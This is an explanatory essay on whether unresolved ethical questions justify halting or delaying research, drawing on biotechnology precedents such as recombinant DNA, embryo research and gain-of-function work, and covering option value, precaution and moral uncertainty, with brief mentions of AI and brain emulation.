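# Whether open ethical questions justify halting or delaying research: precedents from biotechnology and what they suggest for brain emulation and advanced AI

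## What it means to halt research over an open ethical question

Scientists, funders and governments sometimes stop or delay a line of research because nobody has settled whether it is ethical. The best-known early examples date from the 1970s, when biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another and research on aborted fetuses led to street protests in Washington. Similar disputes have followed over human embryos, cloning, laboratory-made strains of bird flu, and edits to the human genome that children inherit. A recent one concerns mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Some people now propose halts outside biology, in advanced AI and in brain emulation, which means software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would.

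A research programme is a set of projects that share an aim and build on each other's results. Testing one cancer drug against twenty kinds of tumour is a programme, and each trial is a project within it. An ethical question about a programme is open if informed people still disagree about the answer, or lack the evidence to give one, when someone has to decide whether the work goes ahead. A halt is any deliberate stop or delay, including one brought about by inaction, as when officials decline to appoint the board whose approval the work needs.

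The most discussed kind of halt is the moratorium, a temporary halt that scientists, a funder or a government declares. The word comes from Roman law, where it meant permission to pay a debt late. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria, on matters from Antarctic land claims to gene splicing. They concluded that anyone designing a moratorium has to specify its scope (what stops), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and its terms for ending, which may be a date, an outside event or a voting procedure. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, hold that an open-ended moratorium is a contradiction in terms, and they add the reasons for the halt and any exceptions to the list of what must be specified.

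Many so-called moratoria fail these tests. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a background paper for the US bioethics commission that reported on cloning in 1997, Cook-Deegan observed that the word sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming, and most contained no explanation of what good the moratorium would do.

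### Three kinds of open question

A hazard question is about what harm the work could cause, such as whether a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus could make people ill if it escaped the laboratory. Nobody may know at the start, but researchers can test whether the bacterium survives outside the flask, and in principle they will find the answer.

A moral-status question is about whether the thing that researchers study or create can be wronged. For example, people disagree about whether a five-day-old human embryo has a claim not to be destroyed for its cells. Embryologists will learn more about the embryo, but their findings will do little to settle that disagreement.

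The remaining kind concerns consent, justice or purpose: whether the people who bear the burdens agreed to them, whether the burdens fall fairly, and whether anybody should pursue the aim. Cloning a child is an example. As Cook-Deegan pointed out, nobody disputes the moral standing of the resulting person. Even if the procedure were safe, there would still be a concern that BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade body, raised in its 1997 *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*: the decision to have the child might include a judgement of the character and accomplishments of the adult whose genes it would carry. Safety tests can't settle whether anyone should choose a child that way, because that is a question about purpose.

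Herzog and Parson classify moratoria a little differently, by what people want from them. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to assess a danger and devise controls. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for opponents who think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. The third type, the bargaining moratorium, belongs mostly to diplomacy. The principled-conflict category includes disputes about both moral status and purpose, which are worth separating. A dispute about moral status is over whether there is a victim at all, while a dispute about consent or purpose assumes we know who counts morally and concerns how to treat them.

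Real disputes usually mix these kinds, and committees tend to focus on the part they can settle. The cloning commission, which had ninety days, called cloning a child "morally unacceptable", but its members struggled to agree on the ethics and based the verdict mainly on health risks to the child. Herzog and Parson found this reasoning oddly remote from most opponents' objections. It also made the conclusion vulnerable, since better technique could remove the commission's stated reason without answering those objections.

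Dual-use research complicates the hazard questions. It has a legitimate purpose, but its results or products could also cause serious harm. A method for making bird flu spread between mammals might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but it might also help someone build one. Experiments can measure how contagious the strain is, but they can't predict who will read the paper. Herzog and Parson note that the safety procedures scientists wrote during the gene-splicing and bird-flu moratoria did not cover deliberate misuse. Researchers can therefore study dual-use hazards only partly, and a halt that lasts "until we know the risk" may have no natural end if the risk depends on other people's intentions.

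### The forms a halt can take

A voluntary moratorium has the least legal force of any kind of halt. Scientists, a scientific society or an industry body declares it, and it binds those who agree to it. Nobody can fine a researcher for breaking one, though colleagues can shun the offender and journals can refuse the paper. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely uses "Asilomar" to mean the whole process in which scientists halt their own work until a meeting can sort out the issues. The name comes from the Californian site where gene-splicing researchers met in 1975.

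A funding bar withholds public money from a kind of research that remains legal if somebody else pays. A legislature, a president or a health department can impose one. It binds only those who want that money, and lawmakers generally know this. Cook-Deegan observed that Congress barred federal funds for embryo research knowing that private clinics would carry on.

A working limit allows research up to a fixed point, such as 14 days of embryo culture, while the moral disagreement remains. Professional guidelines can include such a limit, but only a legislature can make it law, and it then binds every laboratory in the country regardless of who funds the work.

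Under case-by-case licensing, a project is illegal until a regulator approves it. The legislature creates the regulator and sets limits on what it can approve. A refusal halts the applicant's project, but research in the field can continue through the projects that the regulator approves.

A full ban also needs a legislature. It binds everyone in the territory, often under threat of prison, and lasts until the legislature repeals it. It does not apply to laboratories abroad. A treaty might, but Kaan and colleagues explain that it binds only the states that join, that most of them can withdraw, and that in many countries it has no legal force until the legislature passes its own law.

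The form a halt takes can matter more than the strength of feeling behind it. By the mid-1990s the United States, Britain and Germany all opposed changes to the human germ line, meaning the eggs, sperm and early embryos whose DNA passes to later generations. The American advisory committee on gene transfer had announced that it would "not at present entertain" proposals for such changes. Britain's licensing authority had no power to license them, and Germany had made them a crime. In 1995 a group of researchers proposed a way to help women whose mitochondria carried a disease. Mitochondria are small structures in the cell with a few genes of their own. A doctor would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg that had had its own nucleus removed. The child would get the donor's healthy mitochondria, and a daughter would pass them on to her children.

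Few of the people who wrote the rules had this case in mind. By Cook-Deegan's account, the American committee could drop the relevant phrase after public notice, if the proposal needed its review at all. In Britain, the answer depended on how one read the statute. A German couple would have to wait for parliament to change the criminal law. Cook-Deegan took this as a warning against premature bans, but someone who thinks inherited changes are wrong in themselves would consider the German law's rigidity a merit.

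One dispute can involve several forms of halt at once. In 1997, within ten days of the announcement that a Scottish team had cloned Dolly the sheep, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. He also asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily, and BIO backed the request. The bioethics commission then recommended a law that would lapse after three to five years. In 1998, after one scientist promised to clone people before Congress could forbid it, the Food and Drug Administration announced that any such experiment needed its approval. Greely calls that claim of authority "not entirely obvious", but Herzog and Parson found that nobody had challenged it. A Senate bill the same year would have made it a crime to create any human embryo with the technique used for Dolly. Drug companies and medical organisations opposed the bill, and a filibuster blocked it. The funding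 bar applied to universities, the voluntary moratorium to companies, and the FDA's announcement to individuals whom neither would have stopped.

### Who decides, and why ethics committees seldom judge programmes

The bodies that make these decisions have very unequal powers. A scientific society can set norms for its members. A national advisory board can make recommendations, which the government may ignore. A funder can decide what research its own money supports. A statutory regulator can refuse permission, within the limits of the law that created it.

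Most researchers deal with a local ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, or IRB. As *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* explains, universities run some of these committees, governments and funders run others, and some are independent and charge a fee. Researchers submit a detailed plan, called a protocol, and the committee approves it, asks for changes or rejects it.

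An American IRB has considerable power within that task. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no tie to the institution. It can reject a study by majority vote, and the institution's officials cannot then approve it. It can also suspend a study that violates the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. An IRB can therefore halt a single project, but it has almost no way to halt a whole research programme.

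Part of the reason is the text of the rules. Under Section 46.111(a)(2), which covers weighing risks against benefits, an IRB should leave aside the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" that a study produces, such as effects on public policy. This wording remains in the current edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the same paragraph, the IRB counts the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour. It therefore considers the good that knowledge may do but not the harm, which excludes almost all dual-use concerns.

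One argument for the restriction is that, without it, a handful of local reviewers could veto a study because they disliked the policy its findings might support. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, issued by SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, accepts that overreach is a legitimate concern but still recommends that IRBs look beyond the subjects and minimise risks to other living individuals whom a study is likely to expose. That would cover the family of a volunteer with an infectious disease, for example, but not society's interest in whether a technology should exist.

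Much research never reaches an IRB, because the rules apply only to studies of human subjects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that most AI research escapes review because it studies algorithms rather than people.

The unit of review also matters. London and Kimmelman (2019), in *Clinical Trial Portfolios*, argue that research ethics rests on the false presumption that if each protocol is acceptable, the whole enterprise is too. They imagine a drug that already works for one disease and looks promising for two more, with a thousand patients available. One plan runs a 100-patient trial in each promising disease and, if either goes well, a confirmatory trial of 800. The other runs 100-patient trials in ten diseases, with no follow-up. Both plans include the same two promising trials, with identical protocols. In the first plan these trials lead to an answer doctors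 can rely on, while in the second they produce only hints, and the other eight trials expose patients to a drug with little prospect of helping them. A committee reviewing only one of the two shared protocols cannot tell which plan it belongs to.

The argument concerns drug trials and their patients, the subject IRBs know best. It applies at least as strongly to a question such as whether anyone should develop a technique at all, because researchers could develop the technique without that question coming up in any single protocol.

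The scale of an experiment's implications can also make it hard to review. When the Los Angeles physician Martin Cline proposed one of the first attempts at human gene therapy, his university's IRB struggled with the protocol. Cook-Deegan writes that this was partly because the review was local but the experiment had national and even worldwide implications.

Funders can fill some of the gap. Bernstein and colleagues set up a review panel at Stanford University, and an AI funding programme released grants only after researchers had completed the panel's review. The panel considered risks to society as well as to research subjects, and dual use was among the issues it raised most often. It reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who responded to a survey felt it had influenced their project's design. But it too reviewed proposals one at a time, it aimed to reduce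 harms rather than stop work, and the funding programme made the final decision. Legislatures, national boards and gatherings of scientists have made most of the judgements about whole research programmes.

### The cases and the order of decisions

The table lists the main halts. Two of its rows concern gain-of-function research, which means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more dangerous.

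| Case and year | Open question | Who halted | Form of halt | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Could gene-spliced microbes spread disease? | Scientists, through a National Academy of Sciences committee | Voluntary moratorium | Asilomar meeting replaced most of it with graded safety measures |
| IVF research, US, 1980–93 | May researchers experiment on embryos? | Health department, by letting its review board lapse | Funding bar, in effect | Congress removed the obstacle |
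| Fetal tissue transplants, US, 1988–93 | Does using the tissue encourage abortion? | Health department | Funding bar | President Clinton lifted it |
| Embryo culture, UK, 1990 on | Can an early embryo be wronged? | Parliament | Working limit of 14 days, with licensing | No end date |
| Embryo research, US, 1996 on | Same | Congress | Funding bar | No end date; Congress renews it in budget laws |
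| Gain-of-function (bird flu), 2012–13 | Could an altered virus escape, or help an attacker? | 39 influenza researchers | Voluntary moratorium | The researchers ended it |
| Gain-of-function, US, 2014–17 | Same, for influenza, SARS and MERS | Federal government | Funding bar | Government replaced it with case-by-case review |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 on | Is it safe, and may parents choose for descendants who cannot consent? | Scientists; many legislatures | Calls for a voluntary moratorium; national bans | No agreed end; He Jiankui defied the calls in 2018 |
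| Mirror life, 2024 on | Could mirror bacteria evade immune defences? | Scientists | Call for a voluntary halt | To last unless strong evidence of safety appears |

Anyone facing an open ethical question about research first has to decide whether it is a reason to wait at all. If it is, they have to choose a form of halt. Recombinant DNA is the best guide when study can answer the question, and embryo research is the best guide when it cannot. Next, they have to decide exactly which experiments to stop, which caused the most trouble in gain-of-function research. They then have to settle how the halt will end, which American officials repeatedly failed to do for fetal tissue and IVF. Finally, they have to consider whether laboratories elsewhere will observe the halt, which is the main difficulty with heritable genome editing and mirror life. Brain emulation and advanced AI raise the same decisions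 in the same order.

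## Deciding whether an open question is a reason to wait

Almost all research raises some unanswered ethical question, so the existence of one isn't enough to decide whether to halt. Anyone who proposes a halt needs to explain what the delay would achieve. The most precise explanation of what a delay can achieve comes from economics, where it began as an argument about building on wild land.

### Irreversible harm and option value

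*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a development that nobody could undo and whose consequences would become clearer with time. A developer who waits can learn more and still build later. Arrow and Fisher called this advantage of waiting quasi-option value, which economists often shorten to option value. It is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

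*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) models how the prospect of learning more can justify waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dam would earn 2 in its first year. Over the later years it has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 6, an average gain of 2. Building now is therefore worth 4, and building a year from now with no new information is worth 2. But if ecologists will find out within the year how the dam would turn out, someone who waits can build only on good news. Waiting is then worth 5 (half of 10), more than building now. The option value is 3, the difference between the value of waiting with the ecologists' findings (5) and without them (2).

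If the dam earned 4 in its first year instead of 2, building at once would be worth 6 and waiting would still be worth 5. Building at once would then be the right decision, even though the dam is irreversible and the findings are still to come. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the original 1974 argument allowed for this. Irreversibility counts against acting, but other considerations can outweigh it.

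Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the same mathematics describes a firm's option to postpone an investment. The option has value only because the firm learns about future returns while it waits. Likewise, a halt during which nobody learns anything has no option value, however severe the possible harm. Stopping the work may still be justified, but as a ban rather than a delay.

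Much laboratory work is reversible, since a team can stop and destroy its samples. But nobody can undo the escape of a contagious organism, the birth of a child with an altered genome, or the publication of a dangerous method. Delay can also be irreversible, for a patient who dies during it. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD notes more generally that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents.

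### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before the evidence of harm is complete. The mildest well-known version is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It doesn't require anyone to stop an activity. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came out of a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

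*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes stronger versions of the principle. The president of Friends of the Earth presented one at a 2002 Senate hearing on cloning and genetic modification. Under this version, if an activity risks significant damage to health or the environment and scientists are uncertain about that risk, decision makers should prevent the activity until the evidence shows that the damage will not occur. An open question about a hazard is then always a reason to stop.

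Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids everything, because every available step, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. A halt on vaccine research, for example, leaves people exposed to the disease, so the principle rules out the halt as well as the research. He argues that the principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. Sunstein does not object to the mild versions, and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation.

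This objection works well against a principle that covers every kind of risk. It is weaker against one that covers only catastrophes, because sometimes only one of the options could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) examines a rule of that kind, which rejects any option that is sufficiently more likely than its alternative to end in catastrophe, as long as the chances are not negligible. The rule contradicts the modest assumption that, in at least one case where it applies, it is acceptable to run the greater risk in exchange for better results if no catastrophe occurs. Martin Peterson had proved a similar conflict in 2006. His critics replied that the conflict was irrelevant in the cases where precaution matters most, which are those where nobody knows the probabilities or the values at stake share no common scale. Stewart proved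 that the conflict remains in both kinds of case.

The theorem means that someone who adopts the rule can never accept a real increase in the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefit. That doesn't make avoiding catastrophe irrational, but few governments or patients live that way. Stewart also considers a less strict approach, which uses precaution to choose only among the options that are best on some reasonable weighing of probabilities and values.

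### Uncertainty about what is right

A similar argument can be made about moral status. If there is even a small chance that destroying an embryo is as bad as killing a person, doing so for useful knowledge may seem reckless. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord take this kind of reasoning seriously in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Where moral views are comparable, they recommend rating each option on each view, weighting the ratings by how likely one thinks each view is to be true, and choosing the option with the highest total.

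They also show that uncertainty alone settles very little. In their example, a diner mostly accepts ordinary morality, on which a chicken meal scores 99 and a vegetarian one 10, but gives some credence to the view that all animals are equal. Under the animal-equality view, the chicken meal scores −9,900 or −0.99, depending on how the two views are put on a common scale. If the diner thinks there is a 10% chance that animals are equal, the chicken meal's total, weighted by probability, is about −901 on the first scale and 89 on the second, so the same doubts lead to opposite verdicts. Anyone who wants to stop embryo research because embryos *might* matter as much as people therefore needs to defend both the probability they give that view and the scale they use to compare it with others.

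Waiting could also give people time to think the moral question through. MacAskill and his co-authors calculate what such thinking would be worth to a foundation with $10 million to spend on either fighting malaria or improving the lives of hens. Its leader thinks there is a 1% chance that sparing a hen a year in a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy year of human life. On these figures, fighting malaria is the better choice, but the leader should pay up to $3.7 million to know for certain whether that view about hens is true. Studying the philosophical arguments is worth $2.3 million if it gives the right answer 90% of the time, about $300,000 at 75%, and nothing at 70%, because at that accuracy the leader would fund malaria work whatever the result.

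The result for 70% is a problem for many halts over moral status. A government that would make the same decision whatever its ethics commission reported gains nothing by waiting for the report, except perhaps public trust. MacAskill and colleagues suggest making a rough estimate of the chance of a change of mind from how often past study of the question has produced one.

### Whether consent must come first

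Some advocates of waiting hold that nobody may expose people to a risk without their agreement, whatever the expected benefit. Doctors already accept this requirement for research subjects and may not enrol a competent adult who refuses, however valuable the trial. To argue for a halt, these advocates extend the requirement to everyone the research might affect, including a laboratory's neighbours and the descendants of an edited embryo.

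If everyone affected must agree, each person has a veto, and patients who would lose a treatment could veto the halt. A defender of the halt can answer that exposing someone to harm is worse than failing to help them, so the patients' refusal counts for less. That is a respectable moral position, but people disagree about it too. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* requires only an open, informed and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected, not a veto for each of them.

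Even then, delay helps only if somebody uses the time to ask the people affected. A town can debate a high-security laboratory and vote on it within a year, but the great-grandchildren who would inherit a genetic change can't be asked even in thirty years. Their inability to consent may be a permanent objection to heritable changes, or it may be no more of an objection than it is to having children at all. A temporary halt doesn't resolve it in either case.

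### Pinker's argument and the replies

The best-known argument against waiting is *The moral imperative for bioethics*, which the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker published in the *Boston Globe* in August 2015. Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way" at a time when others were calling for moratoria on CRISPR, then a new technique for editing genomes.

Pinker argued that delaying an effective treatment by even a year could mean death or suffering for millions. In 2010, humanity lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to early death and disability, about a third of the potential total. The loss per person had fallen by 35% in two decades, partly because of medical research. Pinker also argued that nobody can forecast the long-range harms that critics warn of, citing old predictions of jetpacks and robot maids by the year 2000 and past denunciations of vaccination, anaesthesia and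 IVF. In his view, society can deal with foreseeable harms "as they arise", and research subjects already have ample safeguards.

Several bioethicists agreed with much of this. Writing the same day, Fernandez Lynch (2015), in *Pinker on the Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, asked why we shouldn't welcome new advances unless there was strong reason to worry. This reverses the Wingspread rule by putting the burden of proof on those who worry. Savulescu (2015), in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?*, imagined a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, so that delaying the cure by a year would lead to 100,000 more deaths.

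But Savulescu rejected the claim that safeguards were ample. He cited a gene-therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer with a mild form of an inherited disease, died. Savulescu had argued that the researchers should have enrolled babies with the lethal form, who had far less to lose. In his view, ethics committees both obstruct good studies and miss dangerous ones. Alice Dreger defended Pinker's main argument but told Pinker much the same about safeguards, according to Nature News' *Bioethics accused of doing more harm than good* (2015). Pinker replied that a failure to protect someone doesn't show that more red tape is the remedy.

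The same article includes less sympathetic responses. Daniel Sokol, a bioethicist and lawyer, wrote that researchers can't judge the potential harms alone, because nearly all of them would sincerely and wrongly think their own work exemplary. Hank Greely suggested that gene splicing may have caused no disasters because of the Asilomar meeting. That suggestion and Pinker's opposite one are both hard to test. Stuart Nicholls and colleagues had reviewed nearly 200 studies of how well ethics oversight works, and most measured administration rather than whether the rules had kept anyone from harm.

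Pinker's premises are also in tension. If predicting more than a few years ahead is futile, so is predicting that a particular line of research will yield a cure, and Pinker himself lists celebrated cancer drugs that disappointed. Savulescu's answer is that one line may be a dead end, but research as a whole saves millions of lives. This is a strong argument against slowing all medical research but a much weaker one against halting one technique, because the money and staff can move to other promising work. The loss from a halt is the difference between what those people would have achieved and what they achieve instead, which is often far smaller than the harm the disease does.

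The advice to deal with harms as they arise is sound when someone can notice the harm and reverse it, as with a drug that regulators can withdraw, but it fails for a contagious organism that has already spread. It also doesn't address disputes about moral status, which Pinker sets aside by calling principles such as "dignity" and "sacredness" nebulous. A writer in The Conversation's *Locking horns over bioethics* found him largely correct but observed that he was making moral presuppositions of his own.

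### Displacement and status quo bias

Displacement, the movement of halted work to other countries, funders or laboratories, weakens the case for many halts. Another principle of the United Nations' Rio declaration addresses this problem for polluting industries, asking states to discourage the relocation of severely harmful activities to other states. If a dangerous experiment moves abroad, the world still bears the risk, and the country that halted it can no longer supervise it. Displacement matters less to people who think the work is wrong in itself. A government that regards embryo destruction as killing has a reason not to pay for it even if private clinics continue it.

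Some opponents of halting research argue that the wish to wait is a bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, review evidence that people favour an option merely because it is the status quo. In one survey of Californian electricity customers, some had a reliable supply and others had an unreliable one at lower rates. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred the service they had, and fewer than 6% of either group chose the other's.

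Bostrom and Ord test for status quo bias by reversing the proposal. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence is asked whether it would be good to lower it. If both changes seem bad, that person needs to explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord accept, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal Test*, that people can often do this. Clarke (2020) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test itself needs modifying.

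The test is most useful against objections to a technology's purpose, such as the complaint that longer lives would be bad for society. It has little force against concerns about hazards, because someone can fear a new strain of virus without believing that the present number of viruses is ideal. Status quo bias can also favour research, since for a laboratory with staff and grants the status quo is continued work. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their opponents could accuse them of a bias towards the new.

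### A simple test

The arguments so far depend on a few quantities, and a formula can show how they interact. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody should use them to settle a real case.

- p is the chance that the work is seriously wrong or harmful, and H is the harm if it is.
- B is the total benefit of the work, and b is the benefit lost for each year of delay.
- T is the length of the delay in years, and q is the chance that the delay answers the question.
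- d is the share of the harm that will happen anyway because others do the work.

Compare going ahead now with waiting T years and then deciding. Assume that one would go ahead after the wait if the question were still open. The wait then prevents harm only if it produces an answer and the answer is bad, which has a probability of q times p. In that event the work stops, which avoids (1−d)H of harm and gives up the benefit B. In every other event the work goes ahead late, at a cost of bT. Waiting is therefore better when

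qp((1−d)H − B) > (1−qp)bT

Now let p = 0.1, H = 100, B = 20, b = 1 and T = 3. Going ahead at once has an expected value of B − pH = 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10, so someone who had to choose today would proceed. The table shows three halts on this work.

| Halt | q | d | Expected gain from waiting (left side) | Expected cost of waiting (right side) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to answer the question, and everyone observes it | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.85 | Wait |
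| Unlikely to answer the question | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.97 | Go ahead |
| Likely to answer the question, but half the harm happens anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.85 | Go ahead |

The work is equally dangerous in all three rows, so the verdict depends on whether the halt can answer its question and whether it binds others. If everyone observes the halt, it needs at least a 36% chance of producing an answer to be worthwhile. If it has a 50% chance, it stops being worthwhile once others would cause more than 23% of the harm anyway, or once it lasts longer than about four years with no better chance of an answer. A halt with poor prospects can still be worthwhile if the danger is grave enough. In the second row, waiting becomes the better choice if H is above 317.

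### Where the test fails

The verdicts depend heavily on what happens if the question stays open. Suppose the total benefit is 10 instead of 20. Going ahead now is worth nothing on average, and going ahead after an unanswered three-year wait is worth −3, so it would be sensible to stop at that point, and the formula no longer applies. Waiting, and going ahead only if the answer is good, is worth 0.63 even when the chance of an answer is only 0.1, so the halt that looked pointless in the second row is now the best choice.

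Supporters of strong precaution think the formula starts from the wrong default. They would stop research until the question is answered, whatever the benefit. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for this kind of halt on work that risks creating conscious software. Supporters of a halt still have to say what would count as an answer, because a halt with no prospect of one amounts to a ban.

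The formula also treats displacement unevenly, because it assumes that others would cause part of the harm but deliver none of the benefit. If foreign laboratories also produced half the benefit, and did so on time, the halt in the third row would sacrifice only half as much. The gain from waiting would be 2.0 and the loss about 1.4, so waiting would again be the better choice. The argument from displacement is therefore strongest where the harm crosses borders but the benefit doesn't, as when a leaked virus could spread worldwide but patients at home would have to go without a treatment.

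A deeper problem is that H and B may not belong on one scale. Someone who thinks that creating and destroying an embryo violates its rights will not accept that curing enough patients makes up for it, any more than they would for killing a research subject. They think rights limit which actions may be weighed against their benefits at all, so they would not treat H as a number to compare with B, however large. The chicken example raises a related difficulty even for people willing to add everything up, since a change of scale can reverse the result.

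No one knows p with much confidence either. If experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 10%, the formula's result for the first row would be to go ahead at the low end and wait at the high end, and published estimates for the bird-flu experiments differ by far more than that. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two reasons to give the worst case extra weight: people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the odds were unfavourable, and worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are clear. Either reason would favour waiting more often than the formula does, but Sunstein's point that a halt also has a worst case applies to both.

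Finally, the formula assumes that the answer will arrive during the wait. Economists call this independent learning, and Fisher and Hanemann contrast it with dependent learning, where only the activity itself produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill an exploratory well to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann write that dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some of the activity, to a degree that depends on how quickly the first small steps yield information. They thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, because biologists can study a valley's plants without damming it.

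Often, the only way to answer an open question about laboratory research is to do some of the research. For example, researchers can't find out whether an altered bacterium can survive outside a flask without altering one. In such cases, they may learn more from a few contained experiments that they can abandon than from three years of waiting. A halt that forbids those experiments makes the question less likely ever to be answered.

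## Pausing long enough to measure a hazard: recombinant DNA in the 1970s

In the early 1970s nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying recombinant DNA, the product of gene splicing, could spread disease. Molecular biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments in July 1974 and resumed most of them in February 1975. In those seven months they agreed on how to contain the hazard but did not have time to measure it. Laboratories measured it later, while working under the new safety rules.

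### From a phone call to a moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, attended a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. She told the class that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg to object, fearing that the altered bacteria might spread among people and give them cancer.

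Pollack also had a broader concern. That month, he and a colleague drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science* asking scientists to consider whether such an experiment needed to be done, not only whether it could be. They never sent it because they feared that the laboratory's director, James Watson, would retaliate. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) reproduces part of the letter.

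Berg was indignant at first but consulted other scientists, and that autumn he postponed the *E. coli* experiment. This history comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. Mertz later found a very efficient way to join SV40 to bacterial DNA, but destroyed the resulting molecules instead of putting them into bacteria. There was some reason for this care, because when Berg had the laboratory's staff tested in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40 (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). None was ill, but the virus had clearly been getting out of its flasks.

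Berg's decision applied only to his own laboratory. By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had made gene splicing easy. They used a single enzyme to cut plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another, then joined the pieces and let *E. coli* multiply the result. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the risks. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the request, and *Science* published it in September.

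Other laboratories were already eager to start. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials and describing what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked about the dangers, he found that the callers hadn't considered them.

The Academy put Berg in charge of its committee, which published its recommendations in July 1974 in what became known as the Berg letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

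- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes which those strains did not already carry, or that combined resistance to several useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter published in 1974, asked scientists to weigh carefully any experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. It also asked the NIH to set up a committee to oversee tests of the hazard and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

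The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the halt to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition meant the halt could end before anyone knew how dangerous the molecules were.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". That can only mean that nobody is known to have broken it, but there is evidence of compliance. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss publicly pledged to stop type 1 experiments already under way. In France, the state research agency imposed similar terms when it reviewed grants that summer, so French scientists who wanted public money had little choice. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian,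 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in the guidelines on both continents.

### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 molecular biologists, all chosen by Berg, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 were American, and the rest came from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

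Three working groups had prepared reports on different kinds of DNA. The group on plasmids presented a long classification of experiments, and the participants began to argue about who was competent to judge the experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked which members of the group had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. By one reporter's account, they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without the categories the group proposed, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

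Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, helped resolve this impasse by promoting biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits and government regulation that scientists might face after an accident. The organisers then worked most of the night on a statement.

The next morning, an overwhelming majority voted to resume work with safeguards. The details were more contentious. When Berg called a vote on the whole document shortly before lunch, Cohen protested that nobody could support a text without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it. Anderson voted in favour, but later said there had been no time to consider all the issues.

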